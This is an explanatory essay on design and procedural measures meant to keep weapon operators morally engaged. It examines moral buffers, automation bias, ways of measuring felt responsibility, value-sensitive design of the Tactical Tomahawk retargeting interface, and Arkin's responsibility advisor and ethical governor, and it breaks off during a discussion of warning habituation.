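# Design and procedural measures to keep weapon operators morally engaged

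## What the measures are meant to prevent, and how success could be measured

Weapon operators are morally engaged when they feel responsible for a decision in proportion to their actual part in it. Armed forces now make many such decisions through a screen, often with a decision-support system (software that gathers information and proposes options or targets, but leaves the decision to a person). For about twenty years, engineers, psychologists and philosophers have worried that these operators may come to feel that the decision was not theirs. They propose remedies ranging from the layout of the screen to the care of the crew after the strike.

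Suppose an officer is watching a pickup truck on video. Software has matched the truck to a wanted militia commander, and a panel beside the video shows the match, a suggested weapon and a forecast of no civilian harm. She reads for forty seconds and clicks "approve", and a crew in another building fires. She and the crew are all operators, meaning people whose decision or action is a direct step in releasing a weapon. If a colleague asks her the next morning who decided to kill the man in the truck, she could honestly name herself, the crew, the superiors who wrote the criteria, or the software. Felt responsibility is her own sense that the decision and its results are hers, and the worry is that she will lose this sense because she can attribute the decision to the crew, her superiors or the software.

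### The moral buffer and its neighbours

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named this worry in the title of an early paper, *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004). In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) describes a moral buffer as a form of distancing, made possible by an artefact or process, that lets people separate themselves ethically from what they do through it. One of her examples is military planning software whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Another is APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Its designers meant it for consultation only, but a doctor who has seen it prove right many times can begin to think that the computer turned off the life support. Cummings offers both examples as arguments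 about what could happen, and she cites no test of whether the dog made any planner feel less responsible.

A buffer is a property of the equipment or procedure, while moral disengagement happens in the person. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argues that people normally refrain from harmful conduct because they would condemn themselves for it, and he describes how they avoid that self-condemnation. They can redescribe the act (a bombing run becomes "servicing the target"), minimize their own role in it, ignore its consequences, or think of the victims as less than human. The officer who tells herself that she only confirmed what the system had found is minimizing her role, and the interface makes that easy to do. Cummings accordingly calls buffers possible conduits for disengagement. But either can occur without the other. A soldier with a bayonet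 can disengage by despising the enemy, and another officer at the same screen might feel fully responsible for what her click does.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it, is a different failure. In one experiment that Cummings cites, 39 of 40 participants followed an automated aid's mistaken directives even though other indications contradicted the aid and they could have checked. This is a fault in handling evidence, and it can occur in someone who feels wholly responsible for the result. Conversely, an operator may check the video frame by frame, correctly conclude that the software has identified the right truck, and still feel that the software chose the person to attack.

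Physical distance is the oldest of these explanations. Cummings draws on the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who holds that resistance to killing falls as distance grows, and on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants refused more often when they could see the person they believed they were shocking. But a soldier only two hundred metres from a house still has a buffer if a tablet recommends which window to hit. Drone crews are far away but may watch their targets closely. Brookman-Byrne (2020) reports in *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies* that Peter Lee, an ethicist who has done field research with British drone crews, warns against assuming that a screen dehumanises the people on it. Moving the operator closer is therefore neither necessary nor obviously sufficient, which is why the proposals concentrate on the screen and the procedure.

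### Feeling responsible, having to answer, and being in control

Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision to others, whether or not one feels responsible for it. Causal control is the difference that a person's own judgement makes to the outcome. In everyday life, the two can fall to different people. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives the example of a parent who may have to answer for a plate that their three-year-old breaks in a gift shop.

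With weapons, each of the three can occur without the others. If a missile develops a fault in flight and falls on a house, an inquiry may blame the manufacturer and ask nothing of the pilot, yet he may feel for years that he killed the family inside. He has the feeling of responsibility without accountability, and he had no control over where the missile fell. When such an experience violates a person's own moral beliefs and does lasting psychological harm, it is called moral injury. Accountability could occur alone among crews of the American Patriot air-defence system, who shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people in the 2003 Iraq war. According to Cummings, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. An operator who lets the ten seconds pass may face a board of inquiry over a decision he barely had the means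 to make. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. An officer who picks targets herself from raw video, in a programme that nobody reviews, has plenty of control but no accountability, and she may still think of herself as merely carrying out policy.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, put a number on the causal part. Call the operator's choice *X* and the software's classification *Y*. Their measure is

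$$\text{Resp}(X)=\frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

where *H(X)* is the entropy of the operator's choices, that is, how uncertain an observer would be about them, and *H(X|Y)* is the uncertainty left once the observer knows the software's output. An operator who approves exactly what the software flags scores 0, because its output settles hers. One whose choices have no connection with the output scores 1. If the software flags half of all cases and she goes along with it nine times in ten, whichever way it points, she scores 0.47. The score would be just as high if her departures from the software's advice were whims, so the ratio shows how much she adds to the outcome and leaves open whether the addition is any good.

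A number like this matters because moral engagement requires a sense of responsibility in proportion to the operator's real part in what happens. Devitt (2022), in a chapter on civilian harm and human-AI teams, places moral engagement between two failures: moral disengagement, in which the operator feels no responsibility, and moral injury, in which the operator feels more responsible than their real part in a large system warrants. Making every operator feel more responsible is therefore not in itself a success. It helps the officer who had forty seconds, good video and the power to refuse, but it would only add guilt for a Patriot operator with a bad display.

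### The chain that every measure assumes

All the proposals depend on the same sequence of cause and effect. A change in the interface or procedure makes operators feel more responsible, that feeling changes their decisions, and those decisions change who is harmed. Each step needs its own evidence, because success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

To support the first claim, researchers would have to randomly assign operators to work with or without the change and compare how responsible the two groups feel. The study would need to involve working operators and last for weeks, because an operator who is shaken by a warning at first may later click past it.

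Most of the difficulty is in the second link, though general psychology gives it some support. People who feel less responsible for an outcome are often more willing to tolerate harm, according to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, and *Tempted to cheat*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, calls for interfaces that make it harder for people to shift responsibility onto the machine. But correlations can mislead here. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes a game in which people divided money with a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Believing that the AI was responsible may have loosened their restraint, or people who already meant to keep the money may have found it convenient to hold the AI responsible.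 Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that changes how responsible people feel and then measures what they decide.

If a new display shows the officer a playground beside the truck and she refuses the strike, she may have refused because she learned about the playground, not because she felt more responsible. A fair test would give both groups the same facts and vary only the element aimed at responsibility. Accountability could also improve performance without making people feel more responsible. Cummings describes an experiment in which participants who had to justify their performance in simulated flights made fewer automation errors and did better overall. They may have checked more carefully only because they expected to be questioned. That possibility matters to anyone who claims that the procedure preserves felt responsibility, though it need not matter to a commander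 who only wants fewer errors.

A refused strike may not save lives, because another crew may take the shot ten minutes later or the target may go on to kill others. Nobody is likely to assign real strikes at random, so evidence on whether the measures reduce harm has to come from simulations with known outcomes and from operational records, checked where possible against independent counts of the dead.

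### How to measure a feeling of responsibility

The easiest way to measure moral engagement is to ask operators how responsible they feel. Douer and Meyer had students sort items as intact or defective with the help of a classification system, then rate statements from 1 to 7. Some statements concerned how much the students had relied on the system, and one said that a person aided by it remains responsible for the process. The ratings correlated strongly with the model's predictions, which suggests that people can judge their own contribution fairly well, at least in a simple task that tells them after every trial whether they were right. But being responsible means more than having contributed. Bandura observes that the most effective functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the effects of their actions. In *Moral disengagement revisited*, Bandura (2017)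 makes a similar point about war, where people can be morally engaged in the mission but morally disengaged in the killing. The question therefore has to mention the deaths, because an operator who answers 7 to "I felt responsible" might mean that she took care to do the job properly.

Ratings also encourage operators to give answers that make them look good, and an interface that keeps telling them they are responsible shows them which answer is expected. Researchers are therefore interested in an indirect sign called intentional binding. When people act voluntarily and the act produces an effect, such as a tone, they judge the interval between the two to be shorter than when a similar movement is involuntary. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* says that this compression "may provide an implicit window into human agency", meaning the sense of being the author of an act and its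 effects.

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, used the method on people who could give another person a painful electric shock in exchange for money, sometimes by free choice and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. Every key press triggered a tone, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from 1 to 1,000 milliseconds. Civilian students and senior officer cadets gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than under orders. Junior officer cadets showed no such difference, apparently because their sense of agency was already low when they were free to choose. Whatever the explanation, a measure that works on university students may have much less effect on junior cadets, or the reverse.

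Researchers disagree about what the compressed interval shows. Caspar and colleagues treat it as a valuable proxy for the sense of agency. On a rival reading, it reflects the belief that the press caused the tone, and intention adds nothing. Even if it is a good proxy for agency, binding and self-report do not measure the same thing. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* reports that an artificial partner strengthened the implicit sense of agency and weakened the explicit one. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets who played drone operators rated themselves less responsible when an AI advised them, while the implicit measure rose in the morally difficult trials. The cadets' two results come from different comparisons, so they do not strictly conflict. Rank may also complicate interpretation. In the second experiment of *Only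 giving orders*, people who received orders showed weaker binding, while the estimates of those in the commander's role did not differ between the free and coercive conditions.

Binding is also practical to measure only in the laboratory. In experiments like these, the effect follows the action within about a second, over many trials, whereas the officer's approval takes effect minutes later, in another building. A shorter perceived interval would be weak evidence that a measure works if what operators say or do did not change.

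Devitt proposes a third method, interviews. In the critical decision method, an established technique, a researcher takes an expert back through a decision step by step. Devitt adds questions about responsibility, agency and capability, and calls the result CDM-R. The researcher asks, for example, at which points the operator felt responsible and exactly when the feeling stopped, where she felt free to apply considerations of her own, and whether she had the skills and knowledge the decision required. Unlike a rating, an interview can show where in the process the operator stopped feeling responsible. If five officers say that the decision stopped being theirs when the suggested weapon appeared, a designer knows which panel to change. Interviews can also reveal the Patriot problem, since an operator can report feeling responsible and incapable at the same time. They depend on memory and candour,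 as ratings do, and take far longer, so they are better suited to finding faults in a design than to comparing two designs across hundreds of people.

### What counts as operational effectiveness

Objections to these measures usually concern effectiveness, and the word covers several things that can move in opposite directions.

The first measure of success is accuracy, which covers two kinds of error: striking what should not be struck and failing to strike what should be. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, students lost one point for rejecting a sound item and two for passing a defective one. Any weapons test must similarly set the penalty for killing a civilian relative to the penalty for letting a combatant escape, and that choice can determine which interface scores best. Testers can also measure undue influence directly. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*,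 participants in a simulated drone task classified ambiguous images as enemies or civilians, received an AI's opinion, could change their minds, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The opinions were random, so following them could not improve accuracy.

More human involvement can reduce accuracy. In an experiment by Douer and Meyer, some students who could sort at best about 69 per cent of items correctly without help were paired with a system that got 87 per cent right. They would have done best by leaving nearly everything to the system, which would have made their share in the decision 12 per cent by the entropy measure. Their actual share was 46 per cent, and they did worse than the system would have done alone. The items were rectangles on a screen, and a real operator may have information that the software lacks. But where she has less, a measure that persuades her to trust her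 own judgement more could get people killed.

Time per decision and the number of decisions handled should be measured separately. An extra thirty seconds of thought is trivial for the officer with one truck, but over a hundred proposed targets in a shift it adds up to fifty minutes. It also means losing any target that will be out of reach in twenty seconds. The Patriot's ten-second veto was efficient, but Cummings, following earlier work on decision support, distinguishes efficiency from effectiveness. Automation can make a system very fast and still useless if its algorithm lacks the knowledge needed for the right answer.

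Commanders care most about whether missions are achieved, but this is the component of success that experiments measure worst. The strike on the truck might be meant to protect a town, and a correct refusal can serve that purpose as well as a hit. If the people who run a test count every refused strike as a failure, their scoring will be biased from the start against any measure that makes operators more careful.

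## Value-sensitive design of the Tactical Tomahawk retargeting interface

Designers decide most of what an operator will see years before she uses the interface, so efforts to protect her sense of responsibility can begin during design. Cummings worked on one such interface in the early 2000s, when the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile. Planners prepared missions for earlier Tomahawks long in advance, and nobody could change a missile's course after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk can fly about a thousand miles, circle over a battlefield and accept new coordinates in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain describe the kind of target the Navy had in mind, an anti-aircraft missile launcher whose position nobody knows until it starts transmitting. The operator who supervises the missiles, known as the controller, may then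 have only minutes to choose a missile and send it to the launcher.

The controller also has other missiles to watch. The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 in a single strike, and diverting one may leave its original target standing. Retargeting therefore requires human judgement that earlier versions of the missile did not need. In *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces*, Cummings (2003) warns that a controller who can retarget a missile "with the click of a mouse" might feel less responsible and decide faster, without properly considering the consequences. In older systems, a junior sailor pressed the button on a commander's order. Cummings expects the moral buffer created by the interface to matter most for the highly trained people who replace that sailor, because they will have the authority to disapprove a launch.

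### Whose values count

Cummings later presented the interface as a case study in value-sensitive design, a method for examining the human values at stake throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began to develop the method in the early 1990s for computer systems in general. Friedman and her colleagues define a value loosely, as something that a person or group considers important in life. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), who reviewed the method's use for autonomous weapons, divides it into three parts. In the conceptual part, designers ask which values are at stake, whose they are, and how to trade one against another. In the empirical part, they study the people who will use the technology or be affected by it. In the technical part, they examine how particular features support or obstruct the values. They are supposed to repeat these parts several times, revising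 each in light of the others.

The case study was partly a teaching example to help engineering professors bring ethics into technical projects. In the conceptual part, Cummings puts human welfare first because engineers have a duty to protect public health, safety and welfare. Cummings also includes accountability and informed consent. For a weapon, human welfare involves the law-of-war principles of discrimination, which requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians.

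Informed consent applies poorly to a missile because the people living near the targeted launcher will never consent to the explosion. A controller can consent to her part in the system if she understands what the software does and what it leaves her to do.

Value-sensitive design distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect stakeholders, whom it affects and whom designers often ignore. Others can sometimes correct this omission. Boshuijzen-van Burken gives the example of electric cars, which governments required to make an artificial engine sound to protect pedestrians. The indirect stakeholders of a cruise missile include everyone near a future target, and they cannot easily take part in its design. The designers do not know who these people will be, and a navy is unlikely to invite citizens of a probable enemy to help design its missile controls. Designers could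 consult people who have lived through air strikes elsewhere, or aid workers who arrived afterwards. They might learn things that naval officers would not think of, such as when families return to a damaged house. This would improve the design, but it would not amount to consent from the people near a future target.

### How much to automate

Cummings and Guerlain used a decision ladder to work through how much of the retargeting decision to hand to a computer. The engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced this type of diagram in 1976 to map what someone has to do and know at each stage of a decision. For retargeting, the stages run from the alert, through finding the missiles that could reach the new target and judging which is best, to the commands that carry out the choice. If a computer takes over several stages, the controller misses what she would have learned from doing them herself. She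 may see a recommended missile without learning what the strike will lose by diverting it.

They combined the ladder with a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless she vetoes it in time. The Patriot crews in 2003 were roughly at level 6. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the operator, and at level 10 it acts without involving her.

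High automation suits the search for candidate missiles. Simple rules determine whether a missile has enough fuel and the right warhead, and checking 128 missiles by hand would overwhelm a controller. Choosing the best candidate is harder to automate, because the controller may know something that isn't programmed into the algorithm. Suppose an intelligence agency expects a second launcher to appear soon, and only one circling missile could reach it. The algorithm may recommend that missile for the first launcher, while a controller who has heard the warning would save it for the second.

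Cummings and Guerlain's ladder helps show where a controller could lose her sense of responsibility, although their analysis does not discuss it. A superior's order can create the same shortcut as a computer's recommendation. If a superior tells her to use a particular missile against a particular target, she has nothing left to decide and only has to enter the commands, so removing the computer's recommendation would not make her feel more responsible.

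Even a controller with complete freedom on this ladder chooses only the missile, because someone else has already selected the target, which reaches her over a data link. She may feel fully responsible for picking a missile with enough fuel but not at all responsible for the deaths it causes. Bandura's distinction between engagement in the mission and engagement in the killing applies to her.

### What the tests measured

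To find out whether the computer should recommend a missile, Cummings and Guerlain tested a paper version of the display on 64 undergraduates from a systems engineering class at the University of Virginia. Each student trained for about an hour and a half, then solved two retargeting problems by circling a missile on a printed table while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch. For one problem, the table showed only the candidate missiles and the time left to decide on each. For the other, it also ranked them as a computer would have, using circles shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. Half the students received intelligence that made the recommended missile the wrong choice.

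The circles made the students significantly faster. The effect was large, accounting for about 37 per cent of the variation in decision time not explained by the experiment's other factors. The circles did not make the students significantly more accurate overall (*p* = 0.222). Students were less accurate when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.024), but they took no longer to decide, perhaps because few of them stopped to resolve the conflict.

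This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. The students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra fact to weigh, so their problem may have been harder. The two groups also seem to have consisted of different students, but the *p*-values for accuracy come from the McNemar test, which is meant for paired answers. Cummings and Guerlain say that the accuracy results do not establish cause and effect. They find support in a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with erroneous advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of things without recommending an action.

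The Tomahawk team did the same in its next prototype. The computer would find the possible missiles and inform the controller (level 7), who would choose among them without advice (level 1). She would lose the time that the circles had saved. Cummings and Guerlain called this a conservative approach to a new kind of weapon interface and planned to reconsider it after testing the prototype.

The new prototype had two screens, one with a map and a timeline of the missiles, the other with the table of candidates and a chat window like those already used on Navy ships. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports tests on 42 Navy personnel, who redirected missiles while answering questions in the chat window. They supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time. With 16, their performance fell significantly on three measures, and the results suggested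 that controllers perform worse once they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. If every missile in a 128-missile strike needed watching, a limit of 12 each would require 11 controllers, which is hard to reconcile with Cummings's separate advice to involve as few people as possible.

The chat window also distracted participants. The experimenters had repeatedly told everyone that retargeting came first, but many participants kept answering messages when an urgent target appeared. Those who were still replying ten seconds after the alert scored worse overall (*r* = −0.29). This correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and Cummings treats the analysis as exploratory because she had not planned it. Still, it suggests that holding back routine messages during a retargeting decision would be an easy way to give the controller more time to think without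 slowing the strike.

The chat questions also measured situation awareness, meaning how well the controller understood what was going on. One was "How many targets have been destroyed?" A controller could answer it correctly without thinking about who had been inside the targets, and none of the sample questions Cummings gives is about people on the ground.

### From the tests to the design advice

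Neither test measured how responsible the students felt. Their task was to pick a missile for a target that someone else had chosen, so they could not show moral engagement by declining to strike. Cummings and her colleagues showed that a recommendation made students faster but not more accurate. She bases her claim that a weapon interface can become a moral buffer on other grounds. The closest she comes to direct evidence is a study in which Friedman and a colleague interviewed 29 male computer science students. The students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors, but this does not show that a weapon operator would feel innocent of a death.

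Cummings bases her design advice on the argument about buffers. She tells designers to consider how automation affects users' sense of responsibility as well as their performance, because the level of automation that seems most effective from a design viewpoint "may not be the most ethical". This goes further than her warning that efficient automation can be ineffective. She asks designers to consider the buffering effect whenever an interface demands a very quick decision, and to be careful about adding anything that makes a weapon interface more like a leisure video game.

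Her example of such an addition is the cartoon dog in the missile-planning software's help feature. The program was built on Microsoft Excel, and its likely user was a mid-career officer with authority to choose both targets and weapons. Cummings argues that such a cheerful figure could increase the detachment of someone who is "planning certain death". She considers the objection that the dog might relieve an already stressed planner, and answers that making the task more fun is the wrong way to reduce stress.

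The dog may not have been a deliberate choice, since Excel came with a cartoon dog among its assistants in those years. That would strengthen the case for reviewing a design for its values, because a review can catch a default that nobody had thought about. Replacing the dog with a question mark would not reduce speed or accuracy, so a designer can reasonably do it on a hunch. Removing a recommendation slows people down, so a commander is entitled to ask for better evidence that removing it helps.

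Cummings also draws on a case where the display was at fault. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. According to the commentators Cummings cites, the investigation found nothing wrong with the hardware or software, but the display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. During combat, controllers had to compare altitudes from different moments and calculate the change in their heads, on scratch pads or on a calculator. They believed the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing away.

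Cummings argues that the problem involved responsibility and accountability as well as usability. But nothing in this account suggests that the crew felt too little responsibility. Someone who believes that an aircraft is diving at his ship may feel fully responsible for the decision and still fire. An arrow marked "climbing" might have done more to protect the passengers than any appeal to the crew's conscience. The Vincennes case is a better example of Friedman and her colleagues' point that a usable design is sometimes necessary for an ethical one than it is of the moral buffer.

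### Value-sensitive design of later weapons

Later researchers have applied value-sensitive design to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets themselves. Ilse Verdiesen suggested this in 2017 and then, with Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum, surveyed Dutch military personnel and civilians. They found that blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety mattered most. Boshuijzen-van Burken objects that some of these are not values. She also faults the survey's scenario, in which an insurgent's car approaches at speed from behind a mountain range. A soldier who has served abroad may recognise the danger at once, while a Dutch civilian may picture something remote, so their answers could reflect different experiences rather than different values. Verdiesen and Dignum used more realistic scenarios in 2022, but did not test them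 on lay people. These studies examine what people consider important about autonomous weapons and do not establish what keeps an operator engaged.

Steven Umbrello's proposals focus less on the operator. In papers from 2019 and 2020, he and his colleagues propose weapons whose software would keep them within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and they consider a weapon that does so ethical. Boshuijzen-van Burken replies that turning legal rules into code itself involves moral choices. For example, someone has to decide how sure the system must be that a person is carrying a rifle, and a lower threshold will identify more people with rifles but also mistake more people with tripods for them. *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (Umbrello, 2021) returns to the role of people, since meaningful human control is the requirement that they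 keep real control over what an autonomous weapon does.

The threshold also exposes a well-known weakness of value-sensitive design, which leads designers to identify conflicting values but gives them no rule for ranking them. Boshuijzen-van Burken illustrates the problem with two firearms. A soldier with an M16 rifle has to move a separate lever before firing, whereas a Glock pistol has its safety in the trigger. The Glock's mechanism protects the user and bystanders from accidental shots, but it also removes a delay that might have protected the person in front of the gun. A vote among stakeholders would not settle this conflict fairly if none of them were potential targets.

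Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren argue that designers need an explicit ethical commitment before they start, or they will be unable to tell moral values from preferences. Cummings was committed to human welfare, but a designer cannot work out from that commitment alone how many seconds of deliberation to allow when the launcher may be about to fire on an aircraft. CAIS's *Designing Value Sensitive AI* reports that researchers were still looking for a clearer process for AI systems in 2026.

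Secrecy makes it hard to check how designers resolve such conflicts. Boshuijzen-van Burken expects security restrictions to exclude outsiders from the technical stage, when the team turns values into features, and suggests using hypothetical cases or meeting each group of stakeholders separately. Such methods can work up to a point. In the Tomahawk project, students tested a printed table in a classroom, and the researchers could write up the results. Outsiders are much less likely to get similar access to the thresholds in a classified target-recognition program.

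It is therefore difficult to establish whether any weapon in service has gone through all three parts. Boshuijzen-van Burken had found no published account of it for any autonomous system by early 2023, though she notes that practitioners may use the method without writing about it. *Shaping technology around the human experience*, a promotional page from her employer, the University of New South Wales, advertises a multi-million-dollar programme for embedding ethics and law in the design of future autonomous weapons. It also claims that the university's method produces better designs, but this is weak evidence because the page is promotional and concerns future weapons. The Tactical Tomahawk did enter service, but Cummings and Guerlain describe a research prototype for a system that had no operators yet, so it is unclear how many of their design choices reached the ships.

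Critics may also suspect that the method makes weapons more acceptable without making them better. Umbrello and his colleagues hope that it will raise the social acceptance of autonomous weapons. Boshuijzen-van Burken, whose research the Australian government funded through a defence research centre, concludes that it can win public support for developing them if designers choose the stakeholders carefully and inclusively. She assumes from the outset that using weapons is not wrong in itself, so long as they promote justice and stay within the law. For someone who wants autonomous weapons banned, the consultation would begin after the most important question, whether to allow them, had been settled. The Tomahawk team did at least give up a feature that made people faster, but it did so for fear of errors, which a navy has its own reasons to avoid. Critics would have less reason for suspicion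 if designers gave up something the military wanted for the sake of the people the missile might hit.

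## Arkin's responsibility advisor: asking the operator to accept responsibility explicitly

The Tomahawk team tried to keep the decision with the controller by leaving something off her screen. A more direct measure is to ask the operator to accept responsibility for what the weapon will do before it is sent out. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a prototype of this with funding from the US Army Research Office. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) call it a responsibility advisor in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. They designed it for robots that would choose and attack targets without a person approving each shot.

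Arkin and his colleagues were answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that fully autonomous weapons are unethical. The law of war requires someone to be responsible for a possible war crime, and Sparrow thinks it would be unjust to blame the commander for what such a weapon does. Arkin and his colleagues believe software can solve this problem by making the assignment of responsibility explicit at every step, though they concede it would be naive to expect the advisor to settle everything.

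The advisor works with another program, the ethical governor, which checks every attack before the robot can carry it out. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the governor's two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may use weapons. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The governor blocks an attack if any prohibition applies or if no obligation does, so a lawful target is not enough. If the attack passes both tests, the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians. The governor relies on the robot being able to tell fighters from civilians, which Arkin and his co-authors admit was beyond the technology of the time in most situations.

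### From the login to the typed name

The operator first enters her name, her military ID number and the date of her latest training. The advisor checks these against a server and denies her access if she is not authorised. She then chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved, and can read each mission's summary and history before deciding.

Next, the advisor displays the mission's obligations to use force one at a time, in plain text. The operator clicks "next" to state that she is aware of and familiar with each one. After each obligation, she sees related cases from the news, each with a description, a summary, the laws of war that applied and a relevance rating. She then goes through any prohibitions that have changed or been added since her training. Finally, she types her name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to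 the governor.

Arkin and colleagues' full design is more demanding than this prototype. The operator would have to tick a box for every obligation, and she could ask for more detail about why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot identifies combatants and how it limits its force. She would also read the verdicts of expert ethicists on similar past missions and confirm that she had considered them.

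This procedure can link a mission to a named person who accepted each rule, but it gives no evidence that she understood them, because she never has to answer a question about them. The display is also lopsided. An operator who trained last week, with no changes since, would click through every obligation to attack and see no screen of prohibitions. Arkin and colleagues reasonably expect her to know the prohibitions from training, but her reminders just before the mission would mostly be reasons to fire.

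When the operator types her name, she doesn't yet know whom the robot will attack. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, summarises a survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. Respondents held soldiers most responsible for the lethal errors of a robot under their direct control, but thought the robot and its maker should take more responsibility as the soldier's control decreased. An operator who shares that view could accept responsibility on the screen without feeling responsible for the robot's later choices. She might be right. If a programmer has encoded a rule badly and the robot kills a family because of it, she has accepted responsibility for a mission with a fault she could not have found. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules and translate them into code, so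 she would not be the only person to answer for the deaths. But her signature would be the easiest to find, and she could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

### Stopping an attack and forcing one

During the mission, the operator can overrule the governor in either direction. Arkin and colleagues represent this with a single variable, permission to fire:

$$P_{\text{final}} = P_{\text{governor}} \oplus O$$

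*P* is 1 if the robot may fire and 0 if it may not, and *O* is 1 if the operator overrides. ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. An override therefore reverses the robot's decision, whether it was to permit or refuse firing.

The operator needs only one command from her console to stop an attack that the governor permits. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that this override is "like a big red button". The display lists the obligations she is neglecting, but she doesn't have to read an explanation or get anyone else's agreement first.

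The operator must do much more to force an attack that the governor forbids. She must review each prohibition she is about to break, along with an explanation of why it applies and any relevant expert opinion, and tick it off. She can ask to see the law itself. A second person, ideally her immediate superior, must send a separate authorisation. The system then logs the override and notifies lawyers in the US military as well as international authorities. Arkin and colleagues expect her to think harder because she knows that this message will be sent. Their argument relies on accountability, and it could hold even if she felt no more responsible than before.

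The overrides for stopping and forcing an attack differ because they allow different mistakes. If the operator wrongly stops an attack, an enemy escapes and may kill someone later, whereas wrongly forcing one may be a war crime. Arkin and colleagues follow the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thinks a commander may break the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe and must then bear the guilt. They would never let the robot make that choice. They generally advise against the override that forces an attack and suggest it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

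Taken literally, their formula can permit the robot to fire when both the operator and the governor have ruled against it. Suppose the operator stops a permitted attack because she has seen children, and then the robot's sensors detect a hospital nearby, so the governor forbids the attack too. *P* for the governor drops to 0 while her override stays at 1, and that combination permits firing. A working system would have to cancel an override whenever the governor's output changed, or give the stop command priority over everything else.

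### The cemetery

In 2006 the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, and Arkin and colleagues later simulated the event. Suppose an officer who last trained in March uses the advisor to prepare a similar mission in June. She chooses a patrol and reads that the robot must attack gatherings of enemy fighters inside a marked zone. Because the rule on cultural property changed in April, after her training, she also has to accept that the robot may not attack near such property, which includes cemeteries. She types her name before the robot takes off.

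An hour later it finds fighters standing among the graves. The obligation to attack and the prohibition both apply. The governor blocks the attack, and the officer sees why.

If the operator believes that one of the mourners is about to order a massacre in a nearby village, she can open the override, reread the rule on cultural property and tick it off. Her superior has to authorise the attack separately, and the lawyers hear about it immediately. If she instead leaves the block in place and the fighters walk out of the cemetery, the governor permits the attack. If she then notices a boy among them, she can press the button to make the robot hold its fire.

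Arkin and colleagues' other scenario comes from footage of an Apache helicopter attack. The crew fired on three men who were planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third, and someone then instructed the pilot to kill the wounded man. Before a similar mission with a robot, the advisor would display the rules about prisoners. The message to the lawyers would be better protection than the two-person rule, which might do little because the wrong in this case began with an instruction. If the superior who gives an illegal order also holds the second key, the operator only has to comply.

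The advisor's only reported test used the same two scenarios. One of the experimenters, posing as a naive user, logged in and prepared each mission, and the team confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared. Arkin and colleagues said they were running further experiments on whether people obeyed the laws of war and the rules of engagement more often when they used the advisor. Those experiments would have measured obedience to rules, not whether users felt more responsible. Arkin's final report, dated September 2009, describes the advisor as "prototyped and demonstrated" and gives no results from users. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers who hand in a project like this to the Defense Department "get little or no feedback".

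### What happens to a warning after three weeks

Without user data on the advisor, the best evidence comes from fields where people routinely confirm prompts, such as computer security. The main finding there is habituation, which means that people respond less to a warning each time they see it. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports that the brain's visual processing areas responded dramatically less the second time a person saw a warning.

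A weaker brain response may not mean worse decisions, so *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) also describes a field experiment. The researchers asked students to download and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students never to install an app that could do any of four things, such as delete their photos or record them at any time, and quizzed them to make sure they knew the list. The students saw about five warnings a day, and roughly a third of these included a forbidden permission.

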